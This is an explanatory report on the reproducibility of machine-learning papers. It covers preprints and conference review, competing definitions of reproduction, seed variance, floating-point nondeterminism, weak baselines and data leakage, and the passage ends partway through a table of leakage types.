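# Reproducibility of machine-learning papers, and code, preprints and archives as substitutes for peer-reviewed publication

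## How machine-learning results are published, and what publication is for

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs which learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most knowledge in the field comes from experiments: researchers train a program, measure how well it performs, and report the result in a paper. Other researchers who try to reproduce the reported results often fail. Much of the work also circulates before or without peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Papers that authors post online themselves, released code, company reports and web archives now serve some of the purposes that only reviewed publication used to serve. How far they can replace it depends on what a machine-learning paper contains and what publication is for.

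### What a paper reports

The typical paper proposes a new method and argues that it beats an older one. A team with a new way of training programs to recognise photographs might test it on CIFAR-10, a commonly used public collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The team trains its model, the program that does the recognising, on 50,000 of the pictures by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The team keeps the other 10,000 pictures, the test set, out of training, because a model can memorise pictures it has already seen and only new ones show whether it has learned anything general. The team then measures the model's accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, and compares it with the accuracy of a baseline, an older or simpler method. If the baseline scores 95.0 per cent and the new method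 95.4, the new method has labelled 40 more pictures correctly.

Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) say in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* that the common task of the field's papers is deciding which of two methods is better, and they criticize how papers do it. Researchers often print the best figures in a table in bold and declare the method with the most bold figures the winner. A margin of 40 pictures is weak evidence that the winner is better, since luck in the random choices of a training run might account for it.

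Around the central table sits everything a stranger would need in order to repeat the experiment. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to go through 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They classed 92 per cent as empirical, the remainder being theory, and checked the empirical ones for seven things:

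- pseudocode, an outline of the method's steps in something close to ordinary language
- the code itself
- at least one dataset that is open to others
- the way the authors divided the data into parts for training and testing
- the hardware
- the software the code depends on
- the setup of the experiment, including settings that the authors chose by hand

A stranger trying to reproduce the paper has to guess or rebuild each missing item. Coakley and colleagues add that not every paper needs all seven items, and that a paper with all seven may still fail to reproduce. Many papers also include ablations, extra experiments that remove one component of the method at a time to see how much it contributed.

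Training code produces a model's weights, and inference code runs the finished model on new inputs. As Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position*, some authors release both, some release neither, and some release only the inference code and weights. In the last case, an outsider can confirm the test score but has almost no way to learn what data and procedure produced the model. Hicsonmez and colleagues also insist that code cannot replace the paper. The paper presents the idea and the reasons for believing it, and the code is useful support only if it does what the paper describes. Anything released with a paper that helps others check it, such as code, data, weights or training logs, is called an artifact.

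### From preprint to proceedings

Authors usually post a machine-learning paper as a preprint on arXiv, a free online server that has taken papers since 1991, and submit it at about the same time to one of the big annual conferences. The three best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track of NeurIPS this year, 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. The first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90.

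For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set a single submission deadline of 6 May. Authors saw their reviews eleven weeks later, on 22 July. From 27 July, they had one week to discuss the paper with the reviewers and the area chair, the researcher who oversees reviews for a batch of papers. Reviewers and area chairs then talked among themselves for another week, and decisions went out on 24 September, twenty weeks after the deadline. The conference is in December. In 2025, the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, just under a quarter.

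The NeurIPS (2026) handbook gives a fair idea of what reviewers see. The main text may run to nine pages. Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The organisers encourage authors to attach code and data, but neither is required, and reviewers need not open the attachment. Authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and report new results there, but they may not revise the paper during the discussion. If the paper is accepted, they get a tenth page and prepare a final version that should take account of the reviewers' comments. NeurIPS then also publishes the reviews, without the reviewers' names. The proceedings of all three conferences are free to read.

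According to the handbook, NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, allows public preprints under the authors' real names. This conflicts with double-blind reviewing, but NeurIPS holds that authors should have "the date-stamp of a public preprint" and be able to share their work promptly. It tells reviewers not to look for the preprint. When reviewers weigh a submission against other recent work, a preprint counts the same as a conference or journal paper. NeurIPS thus already relies on preprint servers to establish who had a result first.

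In medicine and economics, by contrast, a paper counts once a journal has accepted it, and a conference talk is closer to a preview. Authors submit to a journal whenever they are ready, and an editor can send a paper back for revision several times before deciding. A conference cannot do this because its date is fixed. When authors asked in 2025 why they had no chance to answer objections that area chairs raised late in the process, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explained that a fair extra round would take additional weeks and derail the planning of the conference. Machine learning does have journals that review all year round, such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but they play a much smaller role than the conferences. NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 journal papers for presentation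 at this year's meeting, about one for every ninety papers in the main track.

### The jobs of publication

Librarians and information scientists have a standard list of the functions of scientific communication, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Hans Roosendaal and Peter Geurts. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2001) give four functions: registration, certification, awareness and archive. Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues (2004) define them in *Rethinking Scholarly Communication* and describe how the printed journal performed each one.

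Registration lets a researcher claim to have found something first. Journals did this by recording the date each manuscript arrived. Certification establishes that the claim is valid, which journals did through peer review. Awareness, or distribution, lets other researchers learn of the finding, which they did by reading the journal or searching an index. Archiving keeps the record over time, and it happened almost by accident, because libraries around the world shelved copies of the same printed issues. Van de Sompel and colleagues observe that archiving was the only function that many parties carried out at once, while the publisher controlled the others.

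In this report, certification means the assurance, by whatever means, that someone other than the authors has checked a published result. This definition leaves open who does the checking and how thorough it is. It is deliberately weaker than "establishes the validity", which is a strong claim for a process in which three or four busy people read nine pages.

Van de Sompel and colleagues attribute a further function, rewarding, to Roosendaal and Geurts, by which publication counts towards jobs and promotions. The 2001 article does not include it, and *A Perspective on Archiving the Scholarly Web*, by Van de Sompel and Treloar, also lists only four functions. Rewarding is perhaps best seen as a use that employers make of certification. It still matters, because a young researcher who skips the conferences won't have the papers that hiring committees look for on a CV.

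None of these lists includes correction, but it belongs there as a fifth function because an experimental field needs it. Reviewers certify a paper at most once, in the version they were given. If someone discovers two years later that a bug in the code produced the headline number, a system that registered, certified, distributed and archived the paper faultlessly will go on distributing a false result until somebody amends the record or attaches a warning. Conferences make little provision for this. The NeurIPS handbook allows authors to make minor changes for a short period after the meeting.

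Separating the functions matters because different organisations can perform them once papers are digital. Van de Sompel and colleagues made this argument in 2004, using arXiv as their example. A physicist who posted a manuscript there had registered and distributed it, and a network of mirror sites kept copies. arXiv itself offered only light filtering as certification and left anything more thorough to others, chiefly the physics journals that later published many of the same manuscripts. Van de Sompel and colleagues imagined a future in which a paper, a dataset or a piece of software could pass through a chain of separate services, each doing one job, without needing a journal to coordinate them.

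### The substitution argument

If the functions come apart, somebody will ask whether the peer-reviewed venue still has one of its own. The substitution argument answers that it does not:

1. A preprint registers a finding, since it carries a public date, and distributes it, since anyone can read it at once and for nothing.
2. Released code and data let any reader check the result, and this takes care of certification.
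3. Archives preserve the paper and its artifacts.
4. Public criticism, in later papers, on forums or under the code itself, corrects mistakes.
5. Publication has no other job that matters.
6. Therefore science does not need peer-reviewed publication.

The conclusion depends on the fifth step, but people seldom state it, and anyone who takes rewarding seriously will want to dispute it. The motive for the argument has also changed. In 2004 the complaints were about journal prices, copyright and delay. Machine-learning proceedings are free to read, so the remaining complaints are mostly about delay, along with the work of reviewing more than twenty thousand submissions for one conference.

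The best case for the argument comes from David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford University, although he was trying to explain why machine learning has advanced so fast. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits three habits: researchers share their data, they share code that others can run exactly as it stands, and they compete in open contests. Each contest has a public dataset, a fixed task, an agreed metric and a leaderboard that ranks the entries. (The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2024.) Donoho does not credit deep learning, the family of methods behind most recent systems, or the computing budgets of large companies. He thinks that if some other technique had won the early contests, similar investment and similar habits would have produced similar gains.

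Donoho argues that shared data, shared code and contests work only in combination. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders have nothing to run the code on. Without shared code, they can see who won a contest but cannot build on the winning entry. His example is the million-dollar contest that Netflix ran for better film recommendations, which ended in 2009. Without a contest, there is no defined task, and no particular group has a reason to care. When all three are present and easy to use, a researcher can run another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility. Previously, researchers shared some of their code, and readers had to piece together the rest from the text. This made every attempt to reproduce a result uncertain, and experienced researchers learned to distrust results from other groups.

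This makes the second premise much stronger, because it explains why readers who can check a result would bother to. In Donoho's account, they check as a by-product of trying to win. A team that hopes to overtake the leader starts by downloading and running the leader's code, so it finds out right away if the code does not deliver the advertised score. The people checking also understand the problem and have a strong incentive to find a weakness. Donoho compares this to a stock exchange. The trade in code, data and results produces critical review by a whole community, much as trading on an exchange produces prices.

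He also calls articles in the field "highly stereotyped press releases" for the artifacts. In his account, they claim only that a specific workflow, using public code on a specific public dataset, reached a specific score on a specific metric. He admits that this agenda is very limited but considers the limits a virtue, because the literature then becomes "a transcript of actual code executions, and so is, simply, true." If that is right, a referee's opinion on whether to believe the number is unnecessary, because anyone in doubt can run the code.

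Donoho does not call for an end to peer review. He counts published referee reports among the resources of his exchange, and conferences among its institutions. The substitution argument therefore goes further than he does. He also concedes that most of the large company laboratories often share neither data nor models, so their work falls outside the system he describes. Statisticians have supported his general point. The blog post *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023) agreed that progress is much easier when one can repeat an analysis at the press of a button. Others were less sure that this is possible yet. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists the sixteen discussions that the journal printed alongside the article, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

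Defenders of peer review can grant much of this, including that preprints register and distribute results. But they don't accept that releasing code so that any reader can check a result means someone has checked it. Peer review, whatever its faults, assigns named people to read a particular paper and judge it by a particular date. Nobody is assigned to check released code, and competition directs attention to the top of the leaderboard, where few of the year's thousands of papers ever appear. Hicsonmez and colleagues, who want conferences to add checks to reviewing, also point out that code is hard to assess even for someone who has it. A program can reproduce a paper's score exactly and still contain a mistake that makes the score meaningless, such as letting the model train on the test data. The transcript would then be accurate, as Donoho says, but the claim readers take from it, that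 the new method is better than the old one, would be wrong.

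## What it means to reproduce a result

Researchers use "reproduce" in different senses, so two of them can agree on every fact about an attempt and still disagree about whether it succeeded. A program that repeats a paper's score may or may not have reproduced the paper's result, depending on what counts as the result.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and testing on new data

Reproducing a result means reaching a study's conclusions again through independent work. In a rerun, another team runs the original code on the original data. In a reimplementation, the team writes new code from the paper's description, usually keeping the same public dataset. A team can also try the method on data that the original study did not use. This tests how far the finding extends, and a failure does not show that the original experiment was flawed.

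Published terms do not match these distinctions consistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computing conferences, puts badges on papers whose main results another team has obtained. Until May 2020, a successful rerun earned the badge "Results Replicated" and a successful reimplementation earned "Results Reproduced". In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), the ACM announced that it had swapped the two terms to match usage in other sciences. It left existing badges unchanged, so "replicated" on a 2019 paper and "reproduced" on a 2021 paper both mean a successful rerun.

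*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses four terms, one for each combination of same or different data and same or different analysis. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2017) uses five, two of which match the ACM's current pair. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen surveyed more than a dozen such schemes and stopped distinguishing reproduction from replication. In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), he calls a result reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original team shared. This documentation can be text, code or data, and he numbers the types of reproduction from R1 to R4 according to which of these the second team had.

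| | Authors' code and data | New code, same data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, before May 2020 | replicated | reproduced | no separate term |
| ACM, since then | reproduced | replicated | no separate term |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust | replicable with the same analysis, generalisable with a different one |
| Benureau and Rougier | reproducible | replicable | no separate term |
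| Gundersen | reproducible (R4) | reproducible (R3) | reproducible (R2 with the authors' code, R1 without) |

Across Gundersen's types, the more the original authors share, the easier the second team's job becomes, but the less its success proves. An R4 success supports the conclusion for one program on one dataset, whereas an R1 success suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the particular program or dataset. Coakley and colleagues use Gundersen's definition in their study of conference papers.

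Some uses of the word "reproducibility" have little to do with repeating an experiment. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers on the subject and found eight meanings. Three are the familiar repeatability, reproducibility and replicability. The other five concern whether a method adapts to new settings, whether researchers have a sound way to choose between two models, the quality of data and labels, researchers' incentives, and whether anyone can maintain the code. They cite a study of "code smells", which are signs of bad structure in a program, and another of how papers report the human labelling of their training data. There is some reason to group all eight together, since a result based on wrong labels may reproduce perfectly but be meaningless.

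Theorists also define reproducibility formally, as a property of algorithms. In *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), an algorithm is ρ-reproducible if two runs on fresh samples from the same source, with the same internal random choices, give identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ. Very few of the programs behind ordinary machine-learning papers would have this demanding property, but a paper's result can be reproducible in every other sense without it.

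### Outputs, numbers and conclusions

Gundersen also distinguishes between an experiment's outcome, analysis and interpretation. In an image-recognition experiment, the outcome is the label the program gives each test picture, the analysis is the table of error rates, and the interpretation is the conclusion that one method is better. He counts an experiment as reproduced if repeating it leads to the same conclusion, even if the labels and error rates differ.

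Identical outputs are hard to get even from trivial programs. Benureau and Rougier wrote a ten-step random walk in Python and fixed its seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The program still produced different sequences under Python 3.2 and 3.3, because the language's developers had changed how it generates random numbers. For this reason, most people settle for numbers that agree within some tolerance. Under the original rules for the badges, in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, results need only agree within whatever tolerance is acceptable for that type of experiment, and any differences should leave the paper's main claims intact.

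That last condition matters because a reproduction can support a reported number but not the claim based on it. In an invented example, a paper reports an accuracy of 76.4 per cent from a single run of its new method, against 75.0 for the baseline. A second team also gets 75.0 for the baseline, but when it trains the new method five times with different seeds, it gets a mean of 75.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

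To judge whether 76.4 is compatible with the five new runs, the team needs the range in which one further run would probably fall. The 95 per cent prediction interval is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n) = 75.1 ± 2.78 × 0.8 × √1.2 ≈ 75.1 ± 2.4

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of a single run, and the 1/n for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the scatter. The interval runs from 72.7 to 77.5, which includes 76.4, so the team has no reason to think that the authors misreported their number.

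But the paper claimed an advantage of 1.4 points, and the second team found 0.1. The range for the average advantage is narrower, since the scatter of a single run no longer enters:

0.1 ± 2.78 × 0.8 / √5 ≈ 0.1 ± 1.0

The new method might be up to about a point better than the baseline or nearly a point worse, so an advantage of 1.4 is outside the range. This range treats the baseline's 75.0 as exact. If the baseline were also the mean of five runs with the same scatter, the margin of error would grow to about 1.2, which still excludes 1.4. The authors may have had a lucky run, or they may have trained the model several times and reported the best score, since the best of ten such runs would average about 76.3.

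Conversely, a third team using different software might get 71.0 for the new method and 69.6 for the baseline. Both numbers would be far from the published ones, but the difference would match the published advantage of 1.4 points. By Gundersen's definition, the third team would have reproduced the result, unlike the second. That definition seems right for a field whose papers mostly argue that one method beats another.

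### Hard cases

If a paper's code trains the model on the test data by mistake, rerunning it repeats both the mistake and the score, and would earn today's "Results Reproduced" badge. The rerun would also count as a reproduction under Gundersen's definition, because the second team followed the shared documentation and drew the same conclusion. A reimplementation is more likely to expose the mistake, since it would recur only if a programmer working from the paper made it independently. Both approaches are called "reproducing" a result, so a report of success needs to state which one the team used.

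Reimplementations can introduce bugs of their own. In *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, Raff and Farris (2022) describe work from the 1990s in which Les Hatton compared independent programs for the same algorithm and found that, with identical inputs and parameters, they agreed to only one significant figure. When a reimplementation fails to reproduce a result, the fault may lie with the original code, the new code or the paper's description.

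Some results hold up in every rerun and reimplementation, but only on the original dataset. Whether such a result stands depends on how much the authors claimed. The claim that a method beats the baseline on CIFAR-10 has reproduced, but the broader claim that it is better at recognising photographs has not held up. Authors often test the narrower claim and write the broader one. Researchers who tune their methods against the same test pictures for years may also end up with methods that suit only those pictures. Raff and Farris report that studies which rebuilt well-known datasets found no evidence of this, so the general worry may be overdone, but it could still apply to a particular paper.

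Finally, some training runs are too expensive for anyone else to repeat. A guide for artifact reviewers published by cTuning warns that retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so some papers cannot get a badge for reproduced results. The badge rules at secartifacts, a site for security conferences, allow scaled-down experiments if the authors explain convincingly why these are informative. However, a small run tests a different claim, because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) takes up Goodman and colleagues' distinction between a study that is reproducible in principle, because its authors have described and shared enough, and one whose results someone has confirmed. An expensive, fully documented training run that nobody has tried to repeat is reproducible only in principle,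 and it would be misleading to count it as either a successful or a failed reproduction.

### Drummond's objection

Chris Drummond, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, doubts that reruns are worth having. In the 2009 workshop paper *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, he wrote that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", using "replicability" for what a rerun shows. He argued that a second experiment is powerful because it differs from the first, and that a rerun removes those differences.

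His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s, the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many of his contemporaries attributed the variation to something about Jupiter's orbit or its moons. Watching Io again would not have resolved the disagreement, because both explanations predicted the same observations. More than fifty years later, James Bradley found small shifts in the positions of stars that also implied a finite speed, and this convinced most scientists. His experiment had almost nothing in common with Rømer's, so the objections about Jupiter did not apply to it.

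When a reader asked for an example from machine learning, Drummond chose the idea that unlabelled examples can improve a classifier. He argued that rerunning the first such experiment would add no support for the idea, while testing it with other algorithms on other datasets would add a good deal. A rerun can confirm only that the authors did what they reported. He called this policing and thought fraud too rare to justify the effort.

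Drummond returned to the subject in a journal article, *Reproducible research* (2017). By then, supporters of code sharing had adopted the word "reproducibility", so he called what he valued "retestability". He opposed a proposal that journals and conferences should require code and data with every paper. He expected most of the code to go unused, since few papers attract much interest. He also expected that reviewers, having to run the code on top of their other work, would fall back on judgements that are easy to defend. They would check that the code produced the right table and think less about whether the paper was any good, and venues would then accept papers on narrow technical criteria. He objected to making sharing mandatory and to the claim that science had always required it, but not to open data or open-source software as such.

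In *Reproducible Research*, the biostatistician Roger Peng (2012) answers an earlier draft of Drummond's objections. He more or less agrees with them but draws the opposite conclusion. Modern analyses are often too large and expensive for anyone to repeat from scratch, so rerunning the original analysis may be the only check available. He sees shared code as updating the methods section, which can no longer hold everything a reader needs to question a finding. He accepts that much of the code will be poor and little read, but the same is true of open-source software, which is still valuable. He doesn't think code sharing will stop fraud, since a cheat can make the fraud reproducible.

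Gundersen accepts most of Drummond's argument but disputes the vocabulary. He argues that new and different experiments corroborate a hypothesis but do not reproduce anything, because only an experiment can be done again. He agrees that repeating an experiment adds no new evidence for the hypothesis, and says that rerunning it on the same hardware has little if any value. But he holds that a repetition makes people surer of what the experiment showed. If Bradley's result from the stars had differed from Rømer's result from eclipses, astronomers would have wanted to know whether one of the two had made a mistake.

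Benureau and Rougier value reimplementation because new code may avoid an old error, but they think the original code is still needed. Rerunning it matters most when a reimplementation disagrees with the paper, because someone then has to find the step where the two diverge, which is far easier with both programs available.

Raff and Farris take Drummond's side and go further, arguing that released code can do harm. Their example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers. Researchers used the released program or translated it directly into other programming languages, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that its procedure differs from the one in the paper. Raff and Farris suggest that without the code, failed reimplementations would have forced the inventors to correct the paper. They admit that they have no comparable evidence for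 this part of their argument and are unsure how to test it. The example also supports releasing code, since readers could show the discrepancy only because the program was public.

Drummond is right that a rerun provides little evidence about whether an idea is true, but that doesn't make reruns useless. His prediction about reviewing is harder to judge because most leading machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, leave code optional and so have never tried the code requirement he warned against.

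### Verifiability

Checking for fraud, which Drummond dismissed as policing, has since become an aim in its own right. A paper is verifiable if outsiders can check that its numbers came from real experiments, even if they cannot repeat those experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that conferences should settle for verifiability where they cannot enforce reproducibility, and propose that reviewers check training logs and the calculation of the final scores. Drummond could reasonably say in 2009 that fraud was too rare to bother with, but people can now use language models to produce a plausible paper, results included, with almost no effort.

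Verifiability would help when nobody else can afford to repeat a training run, or when an experiment uses private medical records, but it would establish much less than reproducibility. In the invented example, logs would confirm that a run scored 76.4, but its advantage over the baseline would still be due to chance. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authentic logs can come from a model that trained on the test data, and that a determined cheat can forge result files. Reproducing a result doesn't verify the original experiment either. If someone invented a number for a method that happens to work, other teams might confirm the conclusion even though the experiment in the paper never took place.

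## Why repeated experiments give different results

Honest and competent teams can run the same experiment and get different scores. Sometimes the cause is chance or computer arithmetic, and sometimes it is a mistake in the original study, which a rerun may repeat.

### Chance in training

A program usually starts training with random weights and receives the examples in random order. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, chance also affects which actions it tries and how its surroundings respond. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and a different seed produces a different model with a different score. Authors can make a run easier to repeat by publishing the seed, but their method may outperform others only with that seed.

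This scatter lets authors produce a gain from nothing by training several times and reporting the best run. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve. If Φ(x) is the chance that one run ends up less than x standard deviations above the mean, the chance that all of ten runs do is Φ(x)¹⁰. Averaging over this distribution puts the best of ten runs 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the false gain is

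1.54 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 points

The best of five runs would gain 0.9 points, and the best of a hundred would gain 2.0. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a team runs the baseline once and its own, equally good method ten times during ordinary development. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the team's best run beats the baseline ten times out of eleven.

The best-known evidence comes from deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, noted that several well-known collections of code included routines for finding the best seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal that learns to run. They changed only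 the seed, split the ten runs into two groups of five, and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large should almost never arise by chance. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the test covered the whole course of training and neighbouring points are not independent. Still, anyone who saw the two curves labelled as different algorithms would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

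Henderson and colleagues added that published papers often reported only the best few of a larger number of runs, or averaged fewer than five. Colas and colleagues noted in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) that every paper in Henderson's review, including the reviewers' own, used five seeds or fewer. By a standard approximation, a team that wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d between two methods needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs of each, where s is the standard deviation across runs. If s is 0.8 points, detecting a difference of 0.8 points takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a difference of 0.4 points takes 64. Five runs of each give the team that chance only if the difference is about 1.5 points or more.

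Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how reliable published scores were. They took 100 runs of each of several algorithms and repeatedly drew random subsets of the size that the original papers had used, between 5 and 20 runs. The papers' median scores were far too high or too low. Even 50 runs left considerable uncertainty about the median. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track*, cite this study as evidence that apparent progress in reinforcement learning had been illusory for years.

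Researchers today follow this advice unevenly. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) follows it and reports 95 per cent confidence intervals, but still describes small numbers of seeds as "common in practice". It also computes the interval with the large-sample multiplier of 1.96, which would make an interval from five runs about 30 per cent too narrow. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that many language-model researchers save computing time by reporting a single run with a fixed seed.

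Results also depend on which cases happen to be in the test data, and more training runs do not remove that variation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give an example from research on predicting civil wars, where one team reported an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen case with a war as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The team's test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent interval for the AUC of 0.66 to 0.95. Of the 12 papers on civil war that they examined in detail, 9 gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models.

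### Rounding on parallel hardware

Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ because computers round numbers. The usual double-precision format holds about sixteen significant digits. Around 10¹⁶, the numbers it can store are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. The order of addition then changes the answer:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Language models often use a much coarser 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to 1.0. They run on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores and then combine the partial sums. Splitting the sum differently changes the order of addition, which may slightly change the total.

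A slight change in a language model's probabilities can alter its whole answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software normally picks one at random according to these probabilities, but researchers can set the "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable token. Even then, the output can vary between runs when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, but "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent in another. Once two runs choose different tokens, each continues from a different text, and the answers can diverge further.

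Two identical requests can have their sums added in a different order because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. Each user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), gives this explanation for text generation. It rejects the common explanation that the results vary because the cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, and quotes as an example of that view a passage that also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. The standard software fixes the order in which it combines the cores' results, so if the same set of requests arrives together, the answers are always the same.

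To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test on a smaller model. Results can still change with a different GPU or software version. During training, one common operation does depend on which core finishes first, so two training runs with the same seed may not match exactly.

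Yuan and colleagues measured how such differences affect test scores. They ran four small language models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model that writes out long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation in accuracy of 9.15 percentage points in BF16. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely, the standard deviation was zero. Models that give short answers varied less, since they had fewer opportunities to diverge.

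The 9-point figure sounds worse than it is, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. But new methods often beat their baselines by only 1 point, and researchers do use AIME to compare models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which opposes making models deterministic, also cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests.

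Yuan and colleagues advise researchers either to leave random sampling on and average several runs, or to use 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. Researchers who use a company's hosted model run the risk that the company changes or retires it. They also often cannot control the arithmetic or the batch size, which leaves averaging several runs as their only practical choice. Several runs also give readers an estimate of how much the results vary, which a single run at temperature zero cannot provide.

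### Badly tuned baselines

A paper can report every score accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion if its authors tuned their own method more carefully than the older one they compared it with, called the baseline. Training depends on settings that authors choose by hand, called hyperparameters, such as how long to train and how strongly each mistake changes the weights. Authors have good reason to spend weeks adjusting these for their own method. For the baseline, they may keep the default settings or copy values that someone else chose for another dataset.

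In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues searched six conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed new neural methods for ranking films, products and other items to recommend, based on users' past choices. Only 12 had working code and at least one usable dataset, even after the team wrote to authors and waited 30 days for a reply.

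The team ran each of the 12 neural methods on the original authors' data, with the original measures of success and, in all but one case, the hyperparameters that the authors had published as the best. It then added older methods and tuned each by trying 50 combinations of hyperparameters. Some of these methods were very simple, such as recommending what similar users had liked. Simple methods beat the neural one in 8 of the 12 cases. The number rose to 11 when the team included established machine-learning methods without neural networks, such as linear models. The twelfth neural method clearly won on only one of its datasets.

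These results confirmed those of an earlier version of the study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019). In it, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach could reproduce 7 of 18 algorithms and found that simple methods often beat 6 of those 7.

Luck may have affected some close results, because a neural method was compared with as many as thirteen older ones, and the best of thirteen has an advantage from luck alone, like the best of ten runs. But the original papers claimed to improve on the state of the art, and a method that does so should beat all the older ones. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also cite similar work by Rendle and colleagues, who found that many methods for predicting users' ratings, published between 2015 and 2019, did no better than properly tuned older methods.

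In research on metric learning, which trains programs to judge how similar two things are, Raff and colleagues describe papers that combined a new idea with newer network layers and training procedures that the baselines lacked. Crediting the whole gain to the idea made it look much better than it was. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a study by Hidasi and Czapp in which results changed materially depending on whose implementation of a baseline the researchers used. A badly written implementation can therefore make an old method perform worse, even if researchers tune it carefully. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a training procedure from 2024 that seemed to improve on the standard one. Another researcher discovered that the standard procedure had been poorly tuned, but reported this only on Twitter.

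### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model and inflates its score. Kapoor and Narayanan studied it in fields that use machine learning, such as medicine and political science, and identified eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | The team tests the model on the data it trained on |
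| Joint preparation | The team fills in missing values in the training and test data together |
| Joint choice of variables | The team uses the test data when deciding which variables the model should have |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training data and the test data |
| Illegitimate variables | A model that predicts high blood pressure can see who takes drugs for it |
| Information from the future | The model trains on data from later dates than the test data |
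| Related records | Observations of one patient are in both sets, although the claim concerns new patients |
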